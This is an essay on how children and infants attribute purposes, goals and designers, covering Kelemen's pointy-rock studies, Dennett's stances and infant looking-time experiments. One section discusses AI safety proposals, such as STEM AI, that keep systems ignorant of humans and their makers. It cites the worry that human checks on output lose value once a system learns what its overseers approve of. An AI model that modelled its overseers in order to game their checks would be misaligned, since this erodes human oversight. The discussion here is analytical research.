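# Human overattribution of purpose and the unreliability of inferred design

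## What it means to infer a designer

A designer inference is the conclusion that some agent made a thing, or set a task, on purpose. People draw it many times a day about cups and road signs, and they are nearly always right, but they also draw it about things that nobody made. In *Why Are Rocks Pointy?*, Deborah Kelemen (1999) showed schoolchildren of about seven to ten a picture of a pointy rock and offered them two reasons for its shape. One was that bits of stuff had piled up over a long time, and the other was that the rock was pointy so that itchy animals could scratch on it. Many of the children chose the second reason, but undergraduates seldom did. Explaining a thing by what it is for, as those children did, is called teleological explanation.

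Now imagine a computer program that has done nothing except solve puzzles. Nobody has told it about people. But every puzzle has a solution, and the puzzles get harder in steady steps, and from this the program might conclude that someone is setting them. Kumar and Garrabrant, two AI safety researchers, pointed out in a 2019 post that even a task as abstract as puzzle solving contains information about whoever designed the puzzles. (That the information is there does not mean that a program will extract it.)

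The child and the program both seem to infer an author from order. Whether they are making the same inference depends on what each has concluded, and "seeing design" can refer to at least five different conclusions.

### Five claims

1. This movement has a goal (the goal claim).
2. This thing has a purpose (the purpose claim).
3. Someone designed this thing (the design claim).
4. The designer wanted this in particular (the intention claim).
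5. I am myself such a product (the own-origin claim).

Evidence for one of these is not evidence for the next. The following sections use the list to specify what each study shows.

In *Intentional Systems*, the philosopher Daniel Dennett (1971) describes a mouse that can see a cat waiting at one mousehole and cheese at another. Everyone can predict that the mouse will go toward the cheese because they credit it with a goal, but it doesn't follow that the mouse itself exists for a purpose.

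It is easy to move from seeing a purpose to inferring a designer without noticing. Yet most adults with some schooling believe that ears exist for hearing and credit evolution, which they may understand poorly but don't think of as involving a maker. Kelemen and DiYanni (2005), in *Intuitions About Origins*, asked 55 London schoolchildren aged six to ten about both purpose and design. The children chose between a purpose and a physical cause for the first ever bird, monkey, river, mountain, thunderstorm and flood. Later they answered, for each one, whether someone or something made it exist or whether it just happened. For the two animals, they chose a purpose 45% of the time and a designer 66% of the time. For the river and the mountain, they chose a purpose 55% of the time and a designer 42% of the time. Children who gave more purposes tended to give more designers, but the correlation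 was only about .3, so one set of answers accounts for roughly a tenth of the variation in the other.

Some of that looseness is surely noise from a short test. Kelemen and DiYanni also suspect that children chose the physical answers for the animals because those answers sounded like evolution, which many of the children had heard of. Still, nobody could have predicted a child's view of designers from that child's view of purposes.

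People can also infer a designer without mentioning one. The same children answered questions about a hat and a boat. Of those who accepted a purpose for the boat, 83% also agreed, when asked directly, that someone had made it, but only 18% had mentioned both a maker and a use unprompted. People leave out what they take to be obvious, so an answer that gives only a purpose is weak evidence of whether they have inferred a designer.

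When people put an object to a new use, that use doesn't show what its designer intended. *The Design Stance and Its Artefacts* (Vermaas, Carrara and colleagues, 2010) discusses Dennett's example of an old flat-iron that makes a good doorstop. A visitor who had only seen the iron holding a door open would be right that someone designed it but wrong about what the designer wanted. Children seem to distinguish intended purpose from use fairly early, at least for artifacts. Kelemen and DiYanni report that by four or five, they can take an unfamiliar object to be for what its maker made it to do, whatever people usually do with it. The puzzle program has a harder task, because the same puzzles could come from a setter who wants to train it or from one who just needs the answers.

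Almost none of this bears on the own-origin claim. The London children answered questions about birds and rivers, but none about where they themselves came from. A program could likewise be certain that its puzzles have an author without having any view about its own history. To form such a view, it would need to represent itself as a thing in the world that came from somewhere, and it isn't obvious that solving puzzles ever requires that.

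The claims may still grow out of one another as children develop. *Are Children "Intuitive Theists"?* (Kelemen, 2004) proposes one way this could happen. Infants first understand objects as means to somebody's goals. Then they come to see the object as embodying the goal, so that a cup is for drinking even when nobody is drinking. Later, as they learn how people make things, they take the goal to be what caused the object to exist. Where children lack other knowledge, the result is a "default view of entities as intentionally caused by someone for a purpose". This is a hypothesis about the order in which ideas develop. Even if it is correct, an experiment on whether infants understand goals does not test whether they infer a designer.

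### Dennett's three stances

Much of the literature borrows its vocabulary from Dennett, who distinguished three ways of predicting what a thing will do. His example is a chess-playing computer. From the physical stance, one predicts its next move by using the laws of nature to trace the energy of the input through the hardware, which would work in principle but take too long for anyone to finish. From the design stance, one ignores the hardware and follows the program, assuming that each part does its job. From the intentional stance, one treats the machine as a rational agent with goals and information, and asks what the best move would be. The design and intentional stances save work but rely on assumptions. The design stance goes wrong if the machine breaks down, and the intentional stance goes wrong if the machine breaks down or its program plays bad chess. The choice of stance is pragmatic.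 Dennett says the same person can, without contradiction, take the intentional stance as the computer's opponent, the design stance as its redesigner and the physical stance as its repairman.

A person can take Dennett's design stance without believing in a designer. He counts a gardener who expects heavy pruning to produce denser foliage as taking the design stance towards a plant. Vermaas and colleagues argue that his writings contain two design stances under one name. One assumes only that a thing has parts with functions. The other, which they call the intentional designer stance, adds a rational agent who gave the thing those functions. Dennett uses the second when he describes "Mother Nature" as doing the designing, or reverse engineering as reconstructing the original engineers' reasons. So a person who takes "the design stance" may have accepted only the purpose claim or the design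 claim as well, and a reader has to check which.

The distinction also affects how much someone must assume to infer a designer. Vermaas and colleagues rank the stances by the strength of their assumptions. The functions-only version assumes less than the intentional stance. The designer version assumes more, because whoever adopts it has to attribute a purpose to the object and also beliefs and goals to a further agent, who is usually not observed. Kelemen hypothesizes that children infer a designer quite readily, even though these stronger assumptions might seem to make it a last resort.

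### Cheap default or hard-won discovery

A conclusion is a default if a learner reaches it early, with little evidence or effort, and gives it up only when something overrides it. It is a discovery if the learner reaches it only after much evidence has ruled out simpler explanations. The two descriptions therefore predict different things about when the learner will reach the conclusion and how much evidence that will take.

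| | If the conclusion is a cheap default | If it is a hard-won discovery |
|---|---|---|
| Age of onset | Early, before formal teaching | Late, after simpler accounts have failed |
| Evidence needed | One or two cues | Many observations that simpler accounts fit badly |
| Effect of time pressure | Hurried people draw it more often | Hurried people draw it less often |
| False alarms where no designer exists | Common | Rare |

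A false alarm here is a judgment that purpose or design is present when it is not.

No single row settles whether inferring a designer is a default or a well-practised discovery. Speed by itself isn't enough to distinguish the two. Literate adults read a word in a fraction of a second and can hardly help doing so, yet learning to read took them years. Early onset is also weaker evidence than it looks, because children have already met a great many artifacts by the time a psychologist asks them about mountains.

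There is also more than one way to reach a conclusion with little thought. *Structure-function fit underlies the evaluation of teleological explanations* (Liquin and Lombrozo, 2018) reviews the evidence that adults assume purpose by default: people in a hurry accept more purposes that science rejects, and so do people who reflect less. But even hurried adults readily reject the idea that animals grow ears because they need to smell things. A
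general presumption of purpose doesn't explain why they reject that one. Liquin and Lombrozo propose that people rely on a simple cue, which is how well a thing's form suits the proposed function. The cue is often right. Wings, for example, suit flying because selection favoured the wings that flew well. But it can also mislead, since noses are very good at holding up glasses but didn't evolve to do so.

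On this account, the mind need not presume purpose. It uses a quick test that usually works, and false alarms should cluster where form and function happen to match. If the mind does presume purpose, false alarms should also occur where the match is poor. Both accounts imply that the purpose claim is easy to make, but they differ on what would stop a learner from making it.

We also need to read the table separately for each of the five claims, since people could attribute goals more readily than they infer designers. The ages Kelemen gives weakly support this. According to her review, twelve-month-olds already attribute goals to shapes on a computer screen, while children can reasonably be described as thinking that a non-human someone designed nature for a purpose from around age five, which is still well before most of them have learned what makes a rock pointy.

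### When the learner really does have a maker

The question matters for artificial intelligence because some proposals for safer systems depend on what a system does not know, including that it has makers. Developers would confine such a system to a narrow domain and train it, as far as possible, without information about humans or about itself. *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* includes one such proposal, called "STEM AI" after science, technology, engineering and mathematics. Kumar and Garrabrant argue for more work on systems that do not model people, partly because a human check on a system's output is worth less if the system has learned what humans approve of. They do not explicitly ask for a system that is ignorant of its makers, but a system that concludes it has makers has begun to model them. Removing human traces from the training data might work if artificial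 learners find that conclusion hard to reach, but it may achieve little if they reach it by default, from very thin evidence.

Most of the evidence on how readily people infer a designer comes from studies of humans, and it doesn't apply neatly to trained AI systems. Psychologists score children's answers against the scientific account, in which natural things have no designer. But people did design the AI system, choosing its architecture and training data and deciding what the training would reward. The same readiness to infer a designer that gives a child the wrong answer about a rock would therefore give the system the right answer about itself.

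Because of this asymmetry, a correct answer is little evidence of how the learner reached it. A program that decides after three puzzles that somebody must be setting them is right, but it may have reasoned no better than the child did. American children's preference for explaining nature by purpose begins to moderate at around nine or ten, according to Kelemen, and Kelemen and DiYanni think that growing scientific knowledge is the likely reason. But a trained system does have a maker, so learning more would tend to strengthen its early guess that it has one.

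False alarms are also harder to count in a machine. A psychologist can show a child a rock, which nobody designed. The equivalent test for a program would need observations that nobody arranged, but choosing them is already a kind of arrangement. Weather records might come close, since nobody designed the weather, although somebody decided to record it and give the records to the program.

However, the asymmetry covers only the design claim, as applied to the system and its tasks, and the own-origin claim, not the intention claim. Kumar and Garrabrant worry about bugs, cases where developers end up with a system that differs from the one they had in mind. A system with such a bug has a designer who did not want the bug. If the system assumed that all its features were there on purpose, it would be making much the same mistake as the child with the pointy rock.

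## How infants infer goals from movement and agents from order

If Kelemen is right that the idea of design grows out of an understanding of goals, the earliest evidence should show infants understanding goals. Much of that evidence comes from experiments in which infants watch animated circles. Because infants cannot explain how they interpret the circles, psychologists measure how long they look at them.

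The usual method is habituation, in which an infant sits on a parent's lap and watches the same short event repeatedly until they lose interest. Biro, Csibra and Gergely (2007), in *The role of behavioural cues in understanding goal-directed actions in infancy*, ended each showing when the infant looked away for two seconds. They stopped repeating the event once the average look over the last three showings had fallen below half the average over the first three. After habituation, the experimenter changes the event. Infants tend to look longer at events they did not expect, but also at events that are merely new, so a good experiment has to distinguish surprise from novelty.

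### An action, a situation and an end state

Gergely and Csibra (2003), in *Teleological reasoning in infancy*, propose that one-year-olds interpret actions by taking a "teleological stance". The infant represents what the object does, the physical situation around it, and the state in which the movement ends. The infant then applies what Gergely and Csibra call the principle of rational action, checking whether the action is the most efficient way to reach that end state in that situation. If it is, the infant treats the end state as the goal and the action as a means to it, and the situation explains why that means was necessary. If it isn't, the infant treats the end state only as the place where the movement stopped.

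Whether an action has an obvious goal depends as much on the situation as on the movement itself. Csibra (2003), in *Teleological and referential understanding of action in infancy*, gives the example of someone pulling the cork out of a wine bottle. This makes sense as a way of getting at the wine only if the bottle has wine in it, and it would be odd if everybody's glass were already full.

Infants can infer goals without thinking about minds. People can explain a chicken crossing the road by saying that it did so "to get to the other side", or that it "wanted to be on the other side". Csibra and Gergely argue in *The teleological origins of mentalistic action explanations* that infants need only the first kind of explanation, which relates the chicken's walking to the road and a future position without representing any belief or desire. This account assumes less than Dennett's intentional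 stance, although the group's first report used his term.

Csibra and Gergely conceded that looking times cannot rule out that infants attribute mental states. They suggested testing children with autism, who have specific trouble reasoning about what others believe. If interpreting goals depends on a theory of mind, these children should also fail to understand the circles' goals, but Csibra and Gergely expected them to succeed.

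### The circle that jumped

In *Taking the intentional stance at 12 months of age*, Gergely, Nádasdy and colleagues (1995) tested the principle with an animation. Each time, a small circle approached a large circle, jumped over a rectangle that stood between them, and touched the large circle. Gergely reports in *What should a robot learn from an infant?* that adult viewers immediately described the jump as a way of getting to the large circle.

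Once the twelve-month-olds had habituated, the experimenters took the rectangle away and showed two test events in random order. In one, the small circle made the same jump, now over empty space. In the other, it went straight to the large circle. The infants looked significantly longer at the familiar jump, and the straight line did not revive their attention. If they had only memorised the movement, they should have looked longer at the straight line, because it was new.

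A control condition tested whether infants just like watching jumps. During habituation, the rectangle stood behind the small circle, where it blocked nothing, and the circle jumped anyway. These infants then looked equally long at the same two test events. The circles had moved in the same lifelike way in both conditions, but infants formed an expectation about the next approach only if the jump had been necessary.

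A barrier alone doesn't seem to be enough for infants to see a detour as goal-directed. In one experiment in *Nine-months-old infants do not need to know what the agent prefers*, an agent goes around a wall but takes a much wider detour than the wall requires, which separates having an obstacle from having a good reason for the detour. According to the review *Infants' Understanding of Object-Directed Action*, several experiments suggest that inefficiency can stop infants of seven to twelve months from treating an action as goal-directed.

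The age at which this ability appears depends on what the infants watch. *Goal attribution without agency cues* (Csibra, Gergely and colleagues, 1999) found it in nine-month-olds watching the circles, but not in six-month-olds. It appears earlier with other displays. *Teleological Reasoning in 4-Month-Old Infants* reports that four-month-olds were sensitive to irrational feeding, such as bringing food to the back of somebody's hand, but only when the scene included a barrier. Even at three months, before they can reach well themselves, infants look longer at an inefficient reach than at an efficient one if the reach changes the object.

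That is as early as a cheap default would predict, but it doesn't show that the principle is innate. A four-month-old has already watched a great many people do sensible things with spoons, and *Teleological Reasoning in 4-Month-Old Infants* leaves open whether the sensitivity comes from such experience. (Researchers have since adapted tasks of this kind to test neural networks.)

### Goals without signs of life

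In the 1995 animation, the small circle started moving on its own and changed direction, and the two circles took turns contracting and expanding, as if in conversation. Several psychologists had proposed that infants first use such cues, above all self-propulsion, to identify an agent, and only then look for its goals.

Csibra and colleagues removed the signs of agency by having the object fly in from outside the screen, so the infants never saw what had started it. It followed an arc, like something thrown, and landed beside a stationary target. The arc always rose just enough to clear a barrier, whose height varied between trials. After the barrier had disappeared, both nine- and twelve-month-olds looked longer at the old arc than at a new, straight approach. A control condition again ruled out a simple preference for arcs.

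Infants may, though, assume that a moving thing moves itself unless they see otherwise. To test this, Biro and colleagues showed 42 twelve-month-olds what set the object in motion. A yellow circle rolled in, struck a small red circle and stopped, and the red one flew over a column to land next to a large blue circle. The height of the column varied, and the arc varied with it. With the column gone, the infants still looked longer at the old arc than at the straight path (F(1,40) = 4.61, p < .05). The effect is modest, and the experiment had no control group of its own, so it relies on the 1999 control to rule out a preference for arcs.

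Biro and colleagues conclude that infants can attribute a goal to an object's behaviour even if they can see that it didn't move itself. But an adult would call such a projectile well aimed and credit whatever launched it. Looking times cannot show whether the infants connected the goal with the red circle, the yellow one, or neither. That difference matters for a theory of how people come to infer designers, because a designer is someone whose goal explains the behaviour of something else.

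Csibra reports that infants attribute goals more readily to things that move by themselves, and Biro and colleagues conclude that infants soon learn to expect this. But an unpredictable route may matter more. In an experiment that Biro and colleagues describe, infants of six and a half months attributed a goal to a person and to a humanoid robot but not to a moving box. Csibra repeated the box condition but had the box pass an obstacle sometimes on the left and sometimes on the right, and six-month-olds then attributed a goal to it too.

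Csibra and Gergely, in *Teleological understanding of actions*, conclude that the only sign of agency reliably linked to goal attribution is some variability in behaviour that suggests choice. They list the things infants have credited with goals so far, including hands, puppets, robots, boxes, balls and flat shapes on a screen. Infants are therefore extremely permissive about what can have a goal, but much stricter about which movements are evidence of one.

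### Do infants just expect the shortest path?

Csibra and Gergely reject the simpler interpretation that infants have learned that things take the shortest path, and that goals are not needed to explain what they expect. They argue that a path can only be the shortest path to somewhere, so an infant who expects it must already be relating the movement to its end point. On their account, that is what interpreting a movement as goal-directed involves. They add that infants consider more than distance. Infants treat a sequence with fewer steps as more efficient, and do not assume that a short route is better if it means squeezing through a narrow gap.

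The logical part of this reply seems right, but it makes the infants' achievement smaller. If a goal is only the end point by which infants judge a path, attributing a goal is much less than attributing a purpose in the everyday sense. The evidence about costs other than distance is more persuasive. Liu and Spelke (2017), in *Six-month-old infants expect agents to minimize the cost of their actions*, frame the expectation in terms of cost, and *Dangerous Ground* reports that one-year-olds are sensitive to peril in an agent's plans.

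Csibra describes two experiments that are especially hard to explain by path length. In one, by Amanda Woodward and Jessica Sommerville, twelve-month-olds saw a hand touch one of two transparent boxes, open it and grasp the toy inside. The experimenters then swapped the toys. Infants looked longer when the hand touched the same box, which now held the other toy, than when it touched the box that now held the toy it had grasped before. But when the toys were in front of the boxes from the start, so that opening a box accomplished nothing, the infants formed no such expectation.

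The other experiment tested imitation in fourteen-month-olds, who watched a woman lean forward and switch on a light by touching it with her head. Most infants copied this odd method if her hands had been free, but only a minority did if she had been holding a blanket around her shoulders. Infants who saw her holding the blanket seem to have concluded that she used her head because her hands were busy, and that they could use their own hands instead. A rule about short paths would not help infants decide which method to use.

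Infants can also apply the efficiency principle and get the wrong answer. *Infants' Understanding of Object-Directed Action* describes six- to eight-month-olds who watched a hand reach for an object. They looked longer when the hand moved other things out of the way unnecessarily than when the arm snaked around an obstacle in a way that no human arm can. Csibra and Gergely suggest that infants who do not yet know how bodies work rely on rough substitutes, such as geometry and the number of steps. Learning how arms move would correct the mistake without changing the infants' expectation of efficiency.

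### Filling in what the infant cannot see

If infants expect an agent to pursue its goal efficiently in a given situation, they should be able to work out the action, the situation or the goal from the other two. Gergely treats this ability as the main evidence that infants are reasoning and not just recognising familiar movements. In the jumping circle experiment, for example, infants worked out a new action from a known goal and a changed situation.

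Twelve-month-olds can also work out a goal that they never see anyone reach. In an experiment that Csibra describes, a small ball slipped through a gap between two barriers and left the screen. A bigger ball followed but had to go around because it couldn't fit through the gap. The infants never saw it catch the small one. When the experimenters widened the gap, infants looked longer if the big ball still took the detour than if it followed the small one through. Another group was shown the area the balls had moved into. These infants looked longer if the big ball went past the small one, which had stopped, than if it stopped beside it.

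Wagner and Carey (2005), in *12-Month-Old Infants Represent Probable Endings of Motion Events*, noticed that the ending in which the big ball went past also contained more movement, which might have attracted attention by itself. They equalised the movement and tested 20 infants, who looked for an average of 14.59 seconds when the chaser missed and 11.03 seconds when it caught up. Of the 20, 15 looked longer at the miss. Another 23 infants, who saw a beginning without a chase, showed no preference between the endings.

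This result barely counts as a replication. The 20 infants' preference reached significance on a one-tailed test (p = .035), which counts only differences in the predicted direction. The two groups did not differ reliably, so we can't safely conclude that the chase caused the preference. Wagner and Carey describe the ability as fragile. They also tried a version in which one ball followed another closely without gaining on it. Adults saw this as following, not as trying to catch, and infants showed no preference between the endings.

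Infants also seem able to infer hidden obstacles. If an object jumps on its way to a goal and a screen hides the space under the jump, one-year-olds infer that there is something to jump over. They infer something unseen to explain the behaviour they saw, although a barrier, unlike a designer, doesn't need to have plans.

### Working backwards from an action to a goal

The principle of rational action gives a yes or a no. Observers are often less certain than that, and in 2009 the cognitive scientists Chris Baker, Rebecca Saxe and Joshua Tenenbaum proposed a version that comes in degrees, which they called inverse planning. A planner starts with a goal and chooses an action. An observer can run the process backwards, starting with the action and asking which goal would have led a sensible planner to choose it. Bayes' rule gives the answer:

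P(goal | action) ∝ P(action | goal) × P(goal)

The probability of a goal, given the action, is proportional to the probability that an agent with that goal would act this way, multiplied by how probable the goal seemed beforehand. How likely an agent is to act this way depends on the situation, such as where the walls are, and on how efficient the action is, because in the model, agents usually, though not always, choose actions that take little effort.

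A small example with invented numbers shows how this works. A circle crosses a screen by jumping over a barrier that is low, medium or high at random. Suppose that the circle has one of two goals:

- It is trying to reach a target on the other side. In that case, it jumps just high enough nine times out of ten.
- It is jumping for the sake of jumping. In that case, it chooses among the three heights at random and matches the barrier one time in three.

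The observer starts out sceptical and gives the target only a 20% chance of being the goal. Then the circle makes one jump that matches the barrier. The target now scores 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.18, and jumping for its own sake scores 0.8 × 1/3, or about 0.27. Dividing each score by their sum turns them into probabilities, which gives the target a 40% chance. That chance rises to 83% after three matching jumps and 99% after six, the fewest showings that Biro and colleagues' criterion allowed.

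Now suppose there was never a barrier, much as in the control condition. A circle heading for the target would go straight nine times out of ten, so it would jump at most one time in ten. A circle that likes jumping would jump every time. After a single jump, the chance that the circle is heading for the target falls from 20% to about 2% (0.02 divided by 0.82). Jumping is therefore strong evidence against that goal here, although it supported the goal when there was a barrier.

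The calculation also explains why it helps to vary the height of the barrier. A single jump over a single wall could easily be a coincidence, but a series of jumps that each fit a different wall is much harder to explain without the target. Some intentional actions have no external goal to pursue efficiently, and Schachner and Carey (2013) give dance as an example. An observer can explain dance by including the movement itself among the possible goals, as with the jumping circle's second goal.

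Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum compared their model with the judgments of adults who watched a figure move through a maze, so applying it to infants goes beyond their evidence. The formula also divides probability only among the explanations the observer has thought of. If all of these are goals, some goal will seem the most probable even for a falling leaf. The observer has to include the possibility that the movement has no goal and estimate how probable the movement would be in that case.

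### From order to an agent

People often see only the result of a movement. Someone who finds books lined up on a shelf, for example, has to infer that a person put them there. The inference is reasonable because people and animals can make things tidier, while wind and rolling balls nearly always make them messier.

Keil and Newman (2015), in *Order, Order Everywhere, and Only an Agent to Think*, write that, according to several studies, infants intuitively link agents with order within the first year of life. They had published one of these studies in 2010 with Valerie Kuhlmeier and Karen Wynn. Infants saw blocks before and after an object moved behind a screen that hid the blocks. When the object was a rolling ball, twelve-month-olds looked longer if the blocks had gone from disorder to order than if they had gone from order to disorder. Order did not surprise them in this way when the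 object behaved like an agent.

A further experiment compared a mechanical claw with a human hand, and infants again seemed to expect the claw to produce disorder. Seven-month-olds, however, showed no systematic difference in their responses to the events. Infants that young can already interpret goals in some displays, so this result is a reason, though not a strong one, to avoid treating seeing a goal and seeing the work of an agent as one ability. The displays were different, and a more sensitive one might have revealed a difference at seven months.

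Regularity over time may have a similar effect. Bruce Bower reported for *Science News* on a conference talk by the psychologist Lili Ma, who published the research with Fei Xu in 2013. Infants of nine to ten months saw that a mechanical claw or an adult's hand could pick up red and yellow ping-pong balls and drop them into a container. They then watched nine balls roll one at a time down a chute into a transparent tube. Ma concluded that infants think a regular pattern is the result of intentional human action.

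The claw could also move the balls, so the infants must have connected the pattern with the hand because of something they had learned or assumed about hands beyond their ability to move things. They may have understood intentions, but they may also have remembered the many times they had watched hands put things in order, which hardly any infant has seen a claw do.

An agent can also be the best explanation of a single event. In 2005 Rebecca Saxe, Joshua Tenenbaum and Susan Carey showed ten- and twelve-month-old infants a beanbag flying into view from behind a wall, with nobody in sight. The infants looked longer when a hand then appeared on the opposite side of the stage than when it appeared on the side the beanbag had come from. They behaved as if they had inferred an unseen thrower, and they took a hand, rather than another inanimate object, to be the likely source of the motion.

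But the infants did not infer a hidden cause if they had already seen the object move by itself. Biro and colleagues point out that the self-moving object was a furry puppet with a face, so its appearance as well as its earlier movement might have influenced the infants. Either way, the infants could attribute the motion to the object itself without needing a hidden cause.

Adults treat order in much the same way. In a preregistered experiment published in 2018, adults judged whether an agent or an object had been present at a scene. They inferred an agent from orderly outcomes only if nothing in the surroundings could explain the order mechanically. A learned association between order and agents would not, by itself, produce that exception, which suggests that the adults were weighing causes. The experiment cannot show that one-year-olds do the same.

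Infants seem to need less evidence to infer an agent when the outcome is harmful, which fits less comfortably with the idea that they weigh evidence sensibly. In the two experiments of *Agency Attribution in Infancy*, six-month-olds watched a mechanical claw. They later treated it as an agent if it had blocked an agent's goal, but not if it had helped or had just opened and closed a box with physically identical movements. The paper compares this with adults, who regularly put ordinary events down to chance or physical forces but tend to attribute extremely bad outcomes to malevolent agents. Such a bias could be useful to infants, since overlooking an enemy might do more harm than mistaking an object for one, but it would still produce false alarms.

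Except in the case of the claw, infants in these experiments mostly reached conclusions that an adult would accept. A thrower is a good explanation for a flying beanbag, and someone had arranged the ping-pong balls. The infants were also sensitive to relevant details, such as whether a jump was necessary and whether the beanbag had another possible cause. They were ready to detect goals and agents from an early age, and were fairly disciplined in doing so.

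Bower quotes Ma as linking this finding to adults who infer gods from the regularities they see in nature, but that is a large step. The infants inferred that someone nearby had just moved something, which is different from inferring a purpose for a mountain or a bird. Kelemen's hypothesis of promiscuous teleology is that children at first see things of every kind as existing for a purpose, and it needs evidence from children old enough to answer questions about rocks.

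## Children's purposes for rocks, clouds and animals

In the 1920s the Swiss psychologist Jean Piaget asked children where rain, night and the sun come from, and he concluded that young children believe people made everything, a belief he called artificialism. The Centre Jean Piaget's *La représentation du monde chez l'enfant*, a short account of the book that presented these interviews, lists artificialism and animism among the main traits of the child's mind.

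As Kelemen summarises it, Piaget thought that young children cannot conceive of a physical cause at all, so they can explain things only by a maker and cannot see that a mountain and a cup are different sorts of thing. Some children told Piaget that God had made the mountain. He counted those answers as artificialism too, because he argued that a young child cannot grasp anything as abstract as God and must mean a person much like a parent.

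Later findings contradict most of that explanation. Infants already reason about physical causes, and preschoolers know that people make artifacts but not natural things. When London schoolchildren interviewed by Kelemen and DiYanni said that someone had made the first bird, mountain or storm, they named God, Jesus or Allah more than four times in five. They named people about as often when they said that someone had made the first boat or hat.

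Later researchers kept the part of artificialism that concerns purpose, Piaget's report that children think things exist for something. Other psychologists keep finding the same tendency, but they disagree about how far it extends.

### Thorns, emeralds and mountains

Frank Keil's hypothesis, selective teleology, is that children from early on reserve purposes for artifacts and the parts of living things. He suggested that a sensitivity to biological function is innate and helps children tell living things from nonliving ones. In his view, a rock doesn't trigger this sensitivity because its structure is too simple and it has too little obvious use. Children also seem to distinguish whom a purpose serves. In one of Keil's studies that Kelemen describes, three-year-olds thought that the barb on a rose was there for the rose, whereas the barb on barbed wire was there for somebody else.

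Keil tested the limits of the tendency in 1992 by showing kindergartners and second graders either an emerald or a plant and asking why it was green. The children chose between the answer that being green "helps there be more of them" and the answer that tiny parts mix together to give a green colour. As Keil had predicted, the second graders preferred the purpose-based answer for plants and the physical one for emeralds. The kindergartners leaned the same way, but not significantly.

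Kelemen objected to the wording. Keil's purpose explanations all used phrases like "helps there be more" or "it is better for", which people use about living things, so a child could have matched the phrase to the plant without thinking about purposes. Saying that it is better for an emerald to be green sounds strange even to someone who believes that God made emeralds. The kindergartners' answers are also a problem, because if children use purpose to separate living from nonliving things from early in life, the kindergartners should have done so, and they didn't.

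Kelemen's alternative, promiscuous teleology, is that young children do not limit purposes in this way. In *The scope of teleological thinking in preschool children*, Kelemen (1999) points out that adults often haven't either. Before mechanistic science spread, Western people commonly believed that climates, landforms and water sources existed to provide for people and other living things, even though they could tell natural things from man-made ones.

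Keil and Kelemen agree about clocks, pockets and teeth but disagree about mountains and clouds. They probably also disagree about whole animals, since a lion's tooth is for biting but the lion itself isn't obviously for anything. The disagreement may be narrower than it looks, because Keil later suggested that children might come to restrict purposes through learning. If so, Kelemen notes, they still differ over where the tendency comes from but no longer over how widely young children apply it.

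### What preschoolers think things are for

To find out how widely children assign purposes to things, Kelemen introduced sixteen four- and five-year-olds to King Puppet, who liked asking about pictures but wasn't very smart and sometimes asked silly questions. A silly question was one without an answer, such as where you switch the dog on. The children practised telling the puppet when a question was silly and saying "I don't know". The puppet then went through 22 photographs and asked what each thing, and some part of it, was for. Sixteen undergraduates completed the same procedure.

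Children and adults both gave uses for artifacts and body parts, but the children also gave uses for most of the other things. They said mountains were for climbing, clouds were for rain, and lions were for walking or going in the zoo. One child said that a man was "to make money". Ten of the sixteen children gave a use for nearly everything that, on Keil's hypothesis, should have none.

The children weren't just saying anything to satisfy the puppet. When he asked about unfamiliar artifacts, such as a surveyor's instrument with an invented name, they gave a use only 31% of the time and often said they didn't know. But only five of the sixteen ever told him a question was silly, so most of them may not have felt free to reject a question.

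Keil's hypothesis also got some support. The children gave uses for body parts 87% of the time, compared with 56% for whole living things. The undergraduates were less selective than one might expect, giving a use for plants 66% of the time, usually producing oxygen. Only two pictures, a mountain and a cloud, represented nonliving nature. Clouds do bring rain, so a child who says that a cloud is "for rain" may only be describing what clouds do.

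Kelemen designed a second experiment to remove that ambiguity. She sharpened a pencil in front of each of 24 new children and explained that the tip is made for writing, while the shavings aren't made for anything, although somebody might find a use for them. Two characters, Ben and Jane, then disagreed about a series of pictures. Ben might say that a tiger is made for something, such as eating, walking and being seen at the zoo, and that this is why it is here. Jane would reply that a tiger can do all those things but isn't made for them. The child pointed to the character they thought was right.

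The children chose "made for something" 73% of the time for clouds and icebergs, compared with 33% for undergraduates. For a bulge on a mountain, the figures were 83% and 12%. The children made no statistically reliable distinction between jeans, tigers and icebergs, and two-thirds of them chose a purpose for almost every natural thing they saw. This is much better evidence for promiscuous teleology, because a child who only meant "clouds rain" should have preferred the answer Jane offered. But none of the test pictures showed anything as plainly purposeless as the pencil shavings, so a child who just liked the more positive answer would have looked the same as one who believed in purposes.

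The adults chose a purpose for whole living things 69% of the time, about as often as the children did, so the two groups differed on icebergs but not on tigers. Kelemen suspects that some undergraduates disliked saying that a living thing has no reason to exist, and her conversations with several of them afterwards suggested that religious convictions had played a part.

Four-year-olds may also mean something different by "for". In the story used in a third experiment, Ben makes a device for stretching clothes that have shrunk in the wash and gives it to Jane. In one version, she accidentally falls backwards onto it and finds that it has exercised her bad back. In another, she lies on it deliberately every day. When Kelemen asked what the device was for, children chose exercising backs 16% of the time after the single accident and 39% after the daily exercises, compared with 10% and 13%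 for adults. Even in the daily version, the children reliably preferred the use Ben intended.

Kelemen concludes that children and adults share much the same notion of function, and the difference between the versions was not statistically significant. But each version had only eight children, and a rise from 16% to 39% is what we would expect if regular, deliberate use mattered to them. When a four-year-old says that a mountain is for climbing, the child may partly mean that people climb it.

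### Why the rocks were pointy

In her experiments with schoolchildren, Kelemen avoided asking "what is it for?" The first experiment included sixteen children from each of the first, second and fourth grades, with average ages of about seven, eight and ten, and sixteen undergraduates. Each participant saw four pairs of pictures. One picture in each pair showed an extinct animal, and the other showed something nonliving from its habitat: pointy rocks, a still pond, grainy sand or green stones.

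Each pair had three questions, one about a part of the animal, one about a habit of the animal and one about the nonliving thing. Each question offered a choice between a physical answer and a purpose, as with the pointy rock. All the purposes used "so that", which fits a rock as well as an animal and so avoids the problem with Keil's phrasing.

Half of the purposes were self-serving, meaning that the feature benefits the thing that has it. For example, the pond was still so that it would never spill its water. The other half were social, meaning that the feature benefits somebody else. In the social version, the pond was still so that animals could cool off in it without being washed away. Biological functions are mostly self-serving and artifacts mostly serve others, so a child's choice might indicate whether the child thinks of a pond more as a living thing or more as an artifact.

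The table gives the percentage of trials on which each group chose the purpose for a nonliving thing. The last column comes from a second experiment with new participants.

| | Self-serving purposes | Social purposes | Both kinds together | Both kinds, after a lesson on clouds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First graders | 78% | 63% | 71% | 68% |
| Second graders | 72% | 78% | 75% | 72% |
| Fourth graders | 44% | 69% | 57% | 44% |
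| Undergraduates | 13% | 9% | 11% | 11% |

Averages like these could come from a few enthusiastic children and many who were guessing, so it is useful to compare individual responses with chance. Each participant made four choices about nonliving things. Someone guessing at random would pick the purpose at least three times with a probability of 5/16, or about five people in a group of sixteen. Eleven first graders, twelve second graders, seven fourth graders and no undergraduates did so.

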